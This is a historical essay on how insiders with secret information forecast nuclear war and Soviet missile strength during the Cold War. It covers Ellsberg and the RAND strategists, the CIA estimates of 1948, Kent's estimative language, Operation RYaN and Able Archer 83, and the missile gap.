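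The story has one strength as evidence of what Ellsberg himself believed. If he declined a generous pension for the reason he gave, he was acting on a forecast at his own expense. A warning alone would be weaker evidence, because it carries little risk for the speaker and may even help a career. A Commonweal review of the memoir calls Armageddon the analysts' "meal ticket," since RAND's contracts depended on the threat.

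The forecast behind Ellsberg's decision is harder to infer. He joined the staff at 28, 37 years short of a retirement age of 65. Suppose, for illustration, that RAND matched his pension contributions dollar for dollar. If he valued money equally at 28 and 65, and ignored interest and ordinary causes of death, he should have refused only if he thought his chance of living to collect was below one half. That requires an annual risk of major war of at least 1.9%. On the panel's estimate of 1.14%, he had a 65% chance of reaching retirement without a major war and should have joined the plan. His refusal therefore suggests a higher estimate than the panel's, but it need not mean that he thought war nearly certain. Young people also pass up pensions because they would rather have the money now or expect to change jobs, and Ellsberg left RAND in 1970.

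Ellsberg may also have misremembered, since he published the story almost six decades after he joined RAND. He told Mecklin that he had drafted the first part of the book soon after the Vietnam War ended in 1975, so the gap would be about 16 years if that draft included the pension. Around the time the book came out, he thought it "unlikely, very unlikely" that humanity would survive its various dangers (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*). That outlook might easily have led him to remember his younger self as more fearful than he was.

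His memoir also contains contrary evidence. Powers reports that in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962, Ellsberg thought the chance of war was quite small. Perhaps he had changed his mind since 1959, with good reason, because in September 1961 he had learned how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Or he may have expected war eventually, but not that week. Either way, someone inventing a lifelong record of alarm would probably have left out his own calm during the crisis, so its inclusion makes the memoir as a whole somewhat more believable.

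The timing of Ellsberg's refusal also raises doubt about the effect of secrets. New employees usually decide about a pension when they are hired. If Ellsberg did, he refused before he had seen the war plan or inspected the command posts in the Pacific, and he based his expectation on what he had learned by mid-1959. That may have included RAND's early estimates of Soviet strength, which turned out to be far too high.

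He later found many situations in the Pacific in which an officer might feel entitled to launch nuclear weapons without the president's order, and Rice writes that the better he understood the command system, the more danger he felt. Learning the true missile count, however, gave him a reason to think a Soviet attack less likely. In 1961 he also saw the military's estimate that its own strikes would kill about 600 million people. That figure horrified him, but it was a measure of how terrible a war would be, not how likely. Someone who lived with such a number could understandably come to treat the two as the same.

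One other account does describe Ellsberg's colleagues. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers* quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote a history of the nuclear strategists. According to Kaplan, Ellsberg and most of his RAND comrades believed that "some sort of armed conflict" between the superpowers would break out in the coming decade. No such conflict occurred. If a typical analyst put the chance just above one half, that implies nearly 7% a year, more than six times the panel's figure.

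Kaplan's statement and the panel's median can both be true. "Some sort of armed conflict" covers a skirmish in Berlin as well as a world war. Kaplan describes the mood around 1960, and by June 1963 the analysts had lived through the Berlin and Cuban crises without a war. Half of the study's respondents also had no connection with RAND. Where the two conflict, the panel's figures deserve more weight because the members wrote them down before anyone knew the outcome and attached a date. Kaplan's summary and Ellsberg's refused pension are evidence that some RAND analysts were deeply afraid, but weaker evidence of how many were or what odds they would have given.

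### Kahn, Wohlstetter and Schelling

RAND's best-known strategists disagreed in their main writings of 1959 and 1960 about what would make war more or less likely, but they did not give odds like the panel's.

Albert Wohlstetter worried most about surprise attack. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, he attacked the common belief that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. A bomber force deters only if enough of it survives the enemy's first strike, receives its orders and gets through the defenses. In the late 1950s much of the American force sat on a limited number of exposed bases. A Soviet leader who could destroy most of it on the ground might see a chance of winning, or at least of suffering less than he would by waiting. Wohlstetter thought deterrence was achievable but expensive, and that failing to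 pay for it would make war more likely.

Herman Kahn, a physicist, put more emphasis on what would happen if deterrence failed. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) assessed the genetic damage, medical problems and long recovery after a thermonuclear war, and some of the risks that might lead governments to weigh war against the alternatives. He distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring extreme provocations elsewhere and smaller acts of aggression. A country that succeeded at the first might still fail at the others. Kahn thought that a leader under enough pressure might choose war, so governments could not rely on the horror of nuclear weapons to prevent their use. Waltz later argued that no gain could be worth the loss of a few cities, which left little room for a leader to make that choice.

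The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, described how war could start between two sides that both wanted to avoid it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar simply to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Two nuclear powers could be in the same position if whoever struck first had a large advantage. A false alarm that neither would otherwise act on might then start a war. Schelling therefore wanted both sides to have forces that could survive an attack, because an enemy who feels safe has less reason to strike first.

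The war panel's answers fit Schelling's account better than Wohlstetter's main fear. The panel attributed 82% of the risk to a crisis or small war escalating and only 7% to an attack out of the blue. Its favorite remedies included weapons that could survive an attack but could not be used for a surprise one. Wohlstetter might have replied that surprise attack had become less likely by 1963 because Washington had taken his advice.

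Unequal access to secrets probably does not explain these disagreements. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than 30 colleagues, including Schelling and Helmer, for criticism and advice on a long RAND memorandum they finished that May, and warned that not all of them would agree with every point. These men knew one another's work and argued over much the same studies. They disagreed about what a frightened leader would do in a crisis, and no secret document at RAND could settle that question.

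## Secret warnings of attack in 1948 and 1983

Unlike RAND's strategists, who argued about how a nuclear war might start, intelligence officers sometimes had to judge whether one was about to. In March 1948 American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would attack Western Europe within weeks. In 1983 Soviet officials asked whether the West was about to fire nuclear missiles at them. Neither attack came. People with secret information disagreed both times, and declassified records show who was frightened and, in part, why.

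### General Clay's telegram

General Lucius Clay, who governed the American zone of occupied Germany, was an unlikely person to raise an alarm. According to the journal VQR, when the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington an analysis of Soviet hostility in February 1946, Clay was appalled because it did not match his daily dealings with Soviet officers. By early 1948 those dealings had worsened. Soviet troops were interfering with trains to Berlin, and in February the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

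On 5 March Clay cabled Washington that he had long thought war unlikely for at least ten years. But in the previous few weeks he had sensed a subtle change in the Soviet attitude, and he now felt that war "may come with dramatic suddenness." He gave no odds or date, and admitted that he had no data to support this, only a new tenseness in every Soviet official he met.

Clay later denied that he had meant to warn of war. The editor of his papers concluded that Clay sent the cable mainly to help the military chiefs get money from Congress, since the head of Army intelligence had recently visited him and told him about their difficulties. If so, the cable is weak evidence even of what Clay believed.

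Officials in Washington still took it as a warning. Steury recounts in *Origins of CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* that General Omar Bradley asked for an assessment of the likelihood of war, and the heads of the intelligence agencies gave the job to a committee chaired by the CIA, which was then six months old. The committee also included members from the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

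### The CIA's answer

The committee soon deadlocked. After some early alarm, no member would say that war was likely, but the military members refused to call it unlikely. Congress was debating the defense budget, and the Army and Air Force members feared that a reassuring answer would cost them money. Naval intelligence, by contrast, resisted any suggestion that war might break out that year.

On 16 March the director of central intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, demanded to know whether the Soviet Union would deliberately provoke war within 30 days, within 60 days, or at any time in 1948. The committee answered no to the first two questions and put off the third. Kuhns's *Assessing the Soviet Threat* quotes the CIA's 16 March daily summary for President Truman, in which analysts wrote more bluntly that Moscow was not "presently prepared to risk war" for its aims in Europe.

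Their calm view stayed secret, but the alarm had public effects. On 17 March Truman asked Congress to bring back the draft. Republican leaders agreed that Congress needed to approve his full $11 billion military budget and give the Air Force more on top of that, according to *Showdown on Way*, a press report of 18 March.

The committee answered the third question in an estimate called ORE 22-48, dated 30 March, which the CIA published on 2 April. The committee concluded that most of the evidence and "the logic of the situation" supported the view that the Soviet Union would not resort to direct military action during 1948. It added that the possibility of such action "must be recognized," particularly if the Kremlin mistook some American move for preparation to attack. The head of Air Force intelligence then submitted a long comment that amounted to a dissent.

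That December the committee's chairman explained the disagreement to Hillenkoetter in a CIA memorandum (1948). The Air Force had been "far more alarmist" than the other members, he wrote, and everyone had noticed a marked change once it won approval for the 70 air groups it wanted. The Army's member had asked him to recommend a military draft in the estimate, and he had refused. He also thought the armed services too readily inferred what the Soviet Union intended from what it could do. The chairman had a stake in the matter, since he was arguing for an independent CIA while two official inquiries were examining it. But his account fits the sequence of events, since the Air Force apparently changed its opinion when its budget changed, with no reported change in the evidence about Soviet plans.

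The analysts who stayed calm had few secrets to work with. According to Kuhns, they relied mainly on reports from diplomats and military attachés, news stories and their own judgment. American agents had barely penetrated the Soviet Union, and the CIA could not use intercepted messages in its publications. An official review found that about 90% of the daily summary came from State Department sources. Of the 38 analysts who covered the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1948, 12 spoke Russian and six had no college degree.

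They reached the right answer mostly through reasoning an outsider could have followed. In July 1948 the same committee examined what Moscow would gain by conquering Western Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo. It thought Soviet forces could take this territory quickly, but that Moscow would see no significant benefit for two or three years and could not hold it through a long war against the United States. Soviet leaders would also risk their hold on power. The committee therefore thought a deliberate attack unlikely before 1950, unless Moscow expected to be attacked or blundered into war.

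The CIA also made a more specific forecast that came true. On 22 December 1947 it told Truman that the Soviet Union would use obstruction and harassment to try to force the Western allies out of Berlin. The blockade began six months later. This forecast deserves more credit than the forecast of no war, because anyone who assumed that things would continue as before would have missed the blockade.

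The blockade made the committee slightly more worried. In September it called the available intelligence "too meager to support a conclusion" either way about a deliberate attack in 1948–49, although it still did not think one probable. Naval intelligence objected that conclusions based on such weak evidence were of doubtful value for planning. By April 1949 the committee again thought a deliberate attack improbable, but it warned that the danger of war by miscalculation had increased. The Army's intelligence chief, this time less worried than the committee, asked it to describe that danger as "small but continuing."

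### Korea and the year of greatest danger

The analysts who were right in 1948 tended to expect Communist governments to avoid big risks, and in 1950 that expectation was wrong twice. In January they wrote that North Korea was unlikely to invade the South unless it gained a clear superiority. On 19 June they estimated that the North could capture Seoul but did not forecast that it would try. It invaded six days later. On 3 October they judged that China would not openly intervene. They repeated their reassurances in eight more daily summaries, the last one three weeks after Chinese troops had entered combat.

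In April 1950 a group from the State and Defense Departments completed NSC 68, a secret paper that urged Truman to rearm on a large scale. It treated the middle of 1954 as the point of greatest danger. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, traces that date to an estimate that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by then, which turned out to be somewhat too high. The CIA had also judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack, but NSC 68 left that judgment out.

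They turned a capability forecast into a warning about intentions. Every military intelligence office and the State Department's intelligence office had also dissented from the CIA's reassuring judgment. The CIA abandoned that judgment under pressure two months later.

After the invasion of South Korea, the official estimates became much more alarming, then gradually calmer.

| Date | Document | Judgment |
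|---|---|---|
| Early April 1950 | CIA estimate ORE 91-49 | Even 200 Soviet atomic bombs would not necessarily lead to an attack |
| April 1950 | NSC 68 | The danger would be greatest in 1954 |
| November 1950 | National Intelligence Estimate 3 | "Grave danger" of war, with Soviet relative strength peaking in about 1952 |
| December 1950 | National Intelligence Estimate 15 | Moscow might already have decided on general war |
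| January 1952 | National Intelligence Estimate 48 | A deliberate global war was unlikely in 1952 |

A National Intelligence Estimate was a formal judgment that the American intelligence agencies agreed on. The agencies had much more information about Soviet forces than the public did, but their forecasts of war still rose and fell with the news from Korea, much as the public's fears did. They issued the December 1950 estimate as Chinese troops were driving American forces south. Three months later, 76% of Americans told Gallup they expected a world war within five years.

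The dates in these documents also kept moving later as they approached. Garthoff describes a series of worst-case estimates of Soviet capabilities, each usually placing the danger one and a half to two years ahead. Intelligence officers considered worst-case estimates prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would lead only to some unnecessary spending. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to US actions.

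A forecast that names a year of greatest danger is almost impossible to score. NSC 68 did not say how likely war was in 1954, only that it would be more likely then than before. Its drafters could also argue afterward that rearmament had prevented war, since American military spending roughly tripled in the three years after the paper was written.

British insiders were calmer. The Joint Intelligence Committee, where the Foreign Office and the armed services agreed on assessments, generally thought the last war had damaged the Soviet Union too badly for it to start another deliberately before the mid-1950s. British military planners assumed Moscow might be ready by 1957 rather than 1954. Canadian officials who studied the fighting in Korea in July 1950 also discounted a major war. A year later Vice-Admiral Eric Longley-Cook, the outgoing head of British naval intelligence, warned that American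 impatience might be a greater danger than Soviet aggression.

Britain and the United States shared a great deal of intelligence, so it is hard to attribute their disagreement to different secrets. British officials had good reasons to hope the calmer view was right, because their country was nearly bankrupt and within range of Soviet bombers. That doesn't make their forecast wrong, but officials who wanted to avoid rearming had interests too.

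### What "serious possibility" meant

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, joined the CIA in late 1950 to help run the new office that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, and directed it from 1952 to 1967. According to *Beacon and Warning*, a history of his years there, Kent hoped to make forecasting a science, but the office's predictive record was mixed. One difficulty was that readers of the estimates could not tell what the office had predicted.

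In March 1951 the office considered whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility." In his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability," Kent recalled that a State Department official later asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

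The people who signed the forecast calling an invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility" had very different probabilities in mind, without noticing that they disagreed. Nobody invaded, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.04 if the phrase meant 20%, 0.42 if it meant Kent's 65%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%, which is 16 times as bad as at 20%.

Kent proposed fixing the meaning of such words. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. Even his own office did not fully adopt the idea. In 1969 his deputy, Abbot Smith, put "probable" at 60% or 65% in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He explained that "possible" expressed no probability and meant only that something was worth bearing in mind.

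The wording of the 1948 and 1950 warnings makes them hard to score. ORE 22-48 recognized the "possibility" of a Soviet attack, and the December 1950 estimate said that the possibility of a Soviet decision for war could not be "disregarded." Someone who put the chance at 1% could have agreed with either statement, and so could someone who put it at 40%. Readers had to judge the likelihood from the tone, which was frightening in the December estimate.

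### The CIA reviews its own estimates

Between 1955 and 1962 the intelligence agencies reviewed their past estimates in nearly 150 "validity studies." Reviewers compared each estimate with later events and judged whether its main conclusions had held up, had been flawed or could not yet be checked. Most of the reviews were favorable, using phrases such as "substantially correct" and "generally accurate." The reviewers gave no percentages, and no common standard for what counted as correct has been found.

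The agencies were reviewing their own estimates, so the favorable verdicts deserve some suspicion. Still, the reviewers focused mostly on mistakes, and some of their admissions were painful. A 1956 estimate had put the chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months at somewhat better than even. The war continued until 1962, and the reviewers blamed the error on an overestimate of France's willingness to face reality.

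The most revealing study, in 1958, covered more than 80 estimates about the Soviet Union made since 1950. Its author thought that by far the greater number of their judgments were sound, but he listed three "truly serious" errors:

- The estimators had not foreseen how Soviet policy would change after Stalin died in 1953, and for a long time they failed to recognize that it had changed.
- They had not even hinted that the uprisings of 1956 in Eastern Europe were possible.
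- They had missed the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955.

He traced these errors to a resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. A forecaster who resists that idea can still have an excellent record, because most things stay the same from one year to the next. This resistance could explain both the CIA's forecasts of peace in 1948 and its failures in Korea. A long run of correct forecasts of peace is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster would notice a war coming.

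In a study of a decade of estimates about India, the reviewers also pointed out that some predictions might have been good when made and then failed because American policy changed, perhaps as a result of the estimate itself.

The agencies let the studies lapse around 1962, and Kent wrote that his office was "much relieved." Abbot Smith had once tried to calculate a batting average for the estimates and given up. He reckoned that nearly 20 years of estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgments, most of them too easy to deserve much credit. Even if 95% were right, he wrote, that would be like a major-league team's average on a sandlot. Many of the harder judgments were conditional on something that never happened.

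Kent recalled that when his office reviewed its estimates, the significant good and bad ones it could identify were mostly about measurable things, such as economic growth or the date a new weapon would be ready. It had much less success judging its estimates of what he called less tangible things. The reviews are therefore weakest as evidence about forecasts of intentions, such as whether Moscow would choose war.

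### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told a conference of his officers that the new American government was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered the KGB to work with military intelligence on a worldwide search for signs of these preparations. They called the operation RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982, so he then led the government that received the operation's reports.

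Much of what outsiders know about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of its instructions in 1991, and East German files released later confirm the outline. The operation worked roughly like this:

1. Headquarters in Moscow assumed that no government could prepare a surprise attack without leaving traces, because officials would have to work late, move to shelters, and stock up on blood and food.
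2. It turned those traces into a list of signs to watch for. By 1984 the list ran to nearly 300 items.
3. It assigned items to KGB stations abroad. In February 1983, for example, it told London to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for unusual numbers of cars outside them. It also asked for any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.
4. Officers sent in what they saw, and headquarters combined their reports and informed the Soviet leadership.

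The reporting rules were the weak point. Gordievsky said that officers in London were less alarmed than headquarters, but that they had to report worrying signs even if they didn't believe them, and none wanted to risk their career by saying the exercise was misguided. Headquarters then took the reports as evidence that the danger was growing and asked for more.

This could happen without any change in Western behavior. Suppose the list had 300 signs, and each had a 5% chance of turning up in a month when nobody was planning an attack. Headquarters would receive about 15 alarming reports that month. If it then demanded greater vigilance, and officers began to count doubtful cases, the rate might double to 10%. Headquarters would get 30 reports and might conclude that the risk had doubled too. To avoid this mistake, it would have needed to know how many signs usually appeared in peacetime,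 and to reward officers for reporting that nothing unusual had happened.

Soviet intelligence had made a similar mistake before. There is evidence that during the Berlin blockade in 1948, its officers were afraid to bring Stalin bad news and exaggerated how well the blockade was working. In 1983, officers told headquarters what it feared. In both cases, secrecy meant that fewer people could correct them.

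The KGB also built a computer model that compared overall Soviet and American strength. It set American strength at 100 and treated a Soviet score of 60 as reasonably safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The model's designers treated relative strength as a sign of intention, believing that Washington would be most tempted to attack when its advantage was greatest. NSC 68 had made much the same argument about Moscow in 1950.

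### Able Archer 83

By autumn 1983 relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad. In March President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a plan for missile defense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy Pershing IIs in West Germany, and Soviet officials feared these missiles could reach Moscow within minutes.

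From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters ran an exercise called Able Archer 83. Staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war, including requests for permission to use nuclear weapons. No troops took part in an attack, real or simulated. NATO held such exercises every year, but this one had some new features, including a new format for nuclear messages. Soviet planners had long worried that the West might use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack, an idea found in their own military writing.

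Soviet forces reacted more strongly than usual. They put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and used helicopters to carry nuclear weapons to some of the units that would use them. Gordievsky reported that on the night of 8–9 November headquarters sent its stations an urgent message about an alert at American bases, and that the message listed preparation for a first strike as one possible explanation.

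Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the alert level. If American forces had gone on higher alert, Soviet observers would have seen them preparing for war during an exercise about starting one. Perroots later wrote that he had not known how serious the Soviet alert was, so he may have made the safer choice because he had less information.

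### The estimate of 1984 and the review of 1990

Britain took Gordievsky's reports seriously. In March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee told ministers that it could not rule out that some Soviet officials had mistaken the exercise for a real threat. The American agencies were much more confident in a Special National Intelligence Estimate that May, writing that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. They knew about the air alert, but thought that Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda aimed at Western voters and that the military activity had other explanations, such as training and caution.

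Reagan had been less sure. A week after the exercise ended, and before the official estimate, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack.

In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secrets, finished a long review of the episode. It concluded that Soviet leaders might well have been genuinely afraid, and that in 1983 the United States may have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." The board especially criticized the agencies for settling on a single explanation and explaining away the facts that did not fit, when they should have told the president that they were unsure. It thought Perroots had made a fortunate decision based on poor information. The government kept the review secret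 until 2015.

The board had good grounds to criticize the agencies' method, even if the agencies were right about the Soviet leadership. A 10% chance that Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack would have been enough to justify making future exercises less provocative, because a frightened government with thousands of warheads is so dangerous. By writing as if the chance were close to zero, the agencies gave policymakers little reason to take precautions.

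### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

Historians still disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. Nate Jones, who spent years getting the American records released, argues that the danger was real. The most important recent evidence for his view is an account that Perroots wrote in 1989 and the State Department published in 2021. Perroots wrote that the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Fighter-bomber units in East Germany were to arm one squadron in each regiment with nuclear bombs and keep those aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. Such an order is hard to explain as propaganda, since the Soviet Union did not publicize it.

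Simon Miles takes the opposite view in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020). He used archives from the former Soviet bloc and found that its intelligence services had watched Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise. RYaN was still being built in 1983, so it could hardly have driven Soviet decisions that November. Mark Kramer, another historian of the Soviet bloc, found no sign in Politburo records that the top Soviet leaders discussed Able Archer at the time. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior commander in 1983, later told an American journalist that he did not remember it.

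East Germany had a spy inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, Rainer Rupp, who passed on thousands of secret documents. Rupp said after the Cold War that he had reported no preparations for an attack. If his reports reached the right people in Moscow, at least one secret source gave them reason to stay calm while RYaN was collecting warning signs. But Rupp's account came years later and flatters him, so it should not carry too much weight.

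The two sides rely on evidence about different people, so both sets of evidence can be accurate. The aircraft on alert show what air commanders did, while the lack of any mention in the Politburo records concerns the political leaders. An alert is also a poor guide to how likely its commander thought an attack was. If being caught on the ground would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, a commander should order the alert whenever he puts the chance of attack above 0.1%. Even a commander who had bombs loaded onto aircraft may therefore have believed that no attack would come.

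Miles and Kramer probably have the better case that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack that week. The lack of evidence in the records is not conclusive, since Andropov was seriously ill and some Soviet military files remain closed, but leaders who expected an attack within days would probably have left more evidence of it. Jones has the stronger case about risk, because armed aircraft on 30-minute alert left less time to correct a mistake. Perroots could not tell how much less time there was when he advised his commander to do nothing.

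## Secret estimates of Soviet missile strength

By 1961, American officials had spent years forecasting how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would soon be able to fire at the United States. These forecasts are easier to check than judgments about how frightened Soviet commanders were in 1983, because missile launchers are large and stay in place, and from 1961 American satellites photographed them well enough to count.

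### The Gaither Committee

In April 1957 the National Security Council, which advises the president, ordered several studies of fallout shelters and civil defense. It gave one to a panel of private experts chaired by H. Rowan Gaither. More than 90 people took part, including advisers and staff, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They drew on secret briefings and went well beyond shelters, examining whether American nuclear forces could survive an attack.

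The committee presented its report on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It warned that Moscow could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the committee warned that Moscow could then destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack during a calm period. The report was top secret, but some of its conclusions soon reached the press.

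President Eisenhower was calmer. Five days after Sputnik's launch he had said that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota," and Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, find that the record supports this. He had also seen photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew over the Soviet Union from 1956. *This Day in US Military History*, a popular account, says the Gaither report impressed him less because of those photographs. That is plausible, because U-2 pictures of aircraft factories were helping to dispel an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. American intelligence had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but according to Garthoff the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 equipped as tankers.

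The intelligence agencies, which had the U-2 photographs, did no better than the committee, so the committee's limited access to secrets does not by itself explain its alarm. In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Their estimates before Sputnik had been better. From 1954 to March 1957 they expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth, but they predicted an earlier date after the first successful Soviet ICBM test.

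The U-2 photographs also missed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the lack of missiles in them did not rule out missiles elsewhere. Eisenhower's calm may have come as much from his confidence in American bombers as from the photographs. *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959) quotes him telling reporters in August 1958 that "the airplane takes care of that deficiency."

Partial access probably helped the committee's influence more than it affected its accuracy. Many people without clearances were alarmed after Sputnik, but they could not claim to have seen secret evidence. When the committee's conclusions leaked, readers had good reason to think they reflected what the government privately knew, and could not check them. Officials remembered the episode. In 1966, when a colleague proposed that a group including outside experts reassess Soviet intentions, a White House aide dismissed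 the idea as "another Gaither panel," according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*.

### Forecasts for mid-1961

The highest numbers appeared in newspapers. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs in 1959, 500 in 1960, 1,000 in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963. Phillips, a retired brigadier general, repeated these figures and attributed them to American intelligence estimates. Pentagon sources had called the figures optimistic for the Soviet side, but he saw "every reason to believe" that Moscow would reach them. He also wrote that the United States had located at least seven ICBM launching sites in western Russia. In August 1960 the intelligence agencies still could not positively identify any launching site other than the known test range.

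Alsop and Phillips were passing on what they had heard from people with clearances, so they were not ordinary outsiders. In January 1959 a CIA official, Grogan (1959), sent colleagues a set of press clippings on the missile gap, one of which cited RAND reports as the source for its count of Soviet missiles. Howard Stoertz recalled in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the early estimates showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could have, depending on whether it ran a crash program. Press reports repeated the numbers more readily than the conditions, which easily turned estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could have into predictions of how many it would have.

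The official forecasts fell as mid-1961 approached, and the agencies disagreed more openly. In February 1960 they agreed on a forecast of 140 to 200 missiles on launchers, in an estimate that the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. At about the same time, Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* forecast about 100. By August 1960 the agencies had given up on a common figure, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list each agency's forecast. The June 1961 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), covered current rather than future strength, and the agencies still disagreed widely.

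| Date | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | | | |
| July 1958 | | | | 1,000 (Alsop) |
| Early 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | About 100 (Time) |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | No more than a few | |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 | |
| **Actual number in 1961** | **4** | | | |

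The true number was four, as both Garthoff and Day (in *Of myths and missiles*) report. Alsop's figure was too high by a factor of 250, and the CIA's August 1960 forecast by a factor of nearly 40. *Time*'s figure was closer than the joint estimate of early 1960, though it probably came from officials too.

Calibration was also poor. The joint ranges of February 1960, June 1961 and September 1961 all missed the true figure in the same direction, and only the Army and Navy, in June 1961, described the force in a way that fits it. The agencies did not say how sure they were of their ranges, but if they had meant that each was 90% likely to contain the true figure, three misses in a row should have been rare.

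### Why the agencies expected so many

The agencies had little direct evidence, so they tried to work out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. In the estimate of February 1960 they reasoned like this:

1. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites.
2. They judged that Soviet leaders would not pay for so many. Only a crash program could produce them by mid-1961, there was no sign of one, and enough American bombers and submarines would survive to retaliate.
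3. They therefore assumed a smaller program, big enough to deter an attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent, and put it at 140 to 200.

So a forecast of capability depended on a guess about intentions. Six months later, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that such calculations varied too much with the assumptions to support reliable estimates. They had also found no launch sites in the field and no sign of troops training to use the missiles. The head of Army intelligence thought these "negative indications" were important evidence, and that the other agencies overestimated Soviet missile strength because they dismissed them.

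A calculation supports him. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes scattered at random over the likely areas, and American photographs covered a fifth of those areas. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the photographs covered half, the chance would be 0.1%. The chance of missing a single complex would be 80% with a fifth of the areas covered and 50% with half. Finding nothing was therefore a reason to lower the estimate well before coverage was complete, provided that analysts could recognize a launch complex.

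The agencies also disagreed about why the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, which Garthoff confirms. The Air Force thought that the missile worked well enough to need no more tests and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so it stood to gain the most from a large Soviet missile threat. It had also been the most alarmed service in 1948. But the Army and Navy competed with it for money, which gave them a reason to prefer low estimates, so their better record doesn't prove they had better judgment. The Army's argument about negative evidence was still sound, whatever its motive.

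Some people in the CIA doubted the danger of a missile gap more than they doubted the estimated missile numbers. An internal memo, *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, complained that theorists of the gap "ascribe perfection to the Russians and imperfection to ourselves" and imagined a very unlikely international situation.

### What the satellites showed

The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes. Their replacement was Corona, a series of satellites that dropped capsules of exposed film to Earth. Gresham describes the first ones as unreliable and easily thwarted by bad weather. Several missions succeeded from the summer of 1961 onward. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, was handing over documents about the problems of the Soviet missile program. Weapons and Warfare notes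 that his material conflicted so much with expectations that it did not change the estimates at once.

The agencies cut their figure from 50–100 launchers to 10–25 in a little over three months, and explained why in the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Analysts had learned from pictures of the Soviet test ranges what a launch site looked like, then searched for the same layout elsewhere. They found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and found nothing at many of the suspected sites. They now believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, so pictures showing no missiles were much stronger evidence of a small force than they had been a year earlier.

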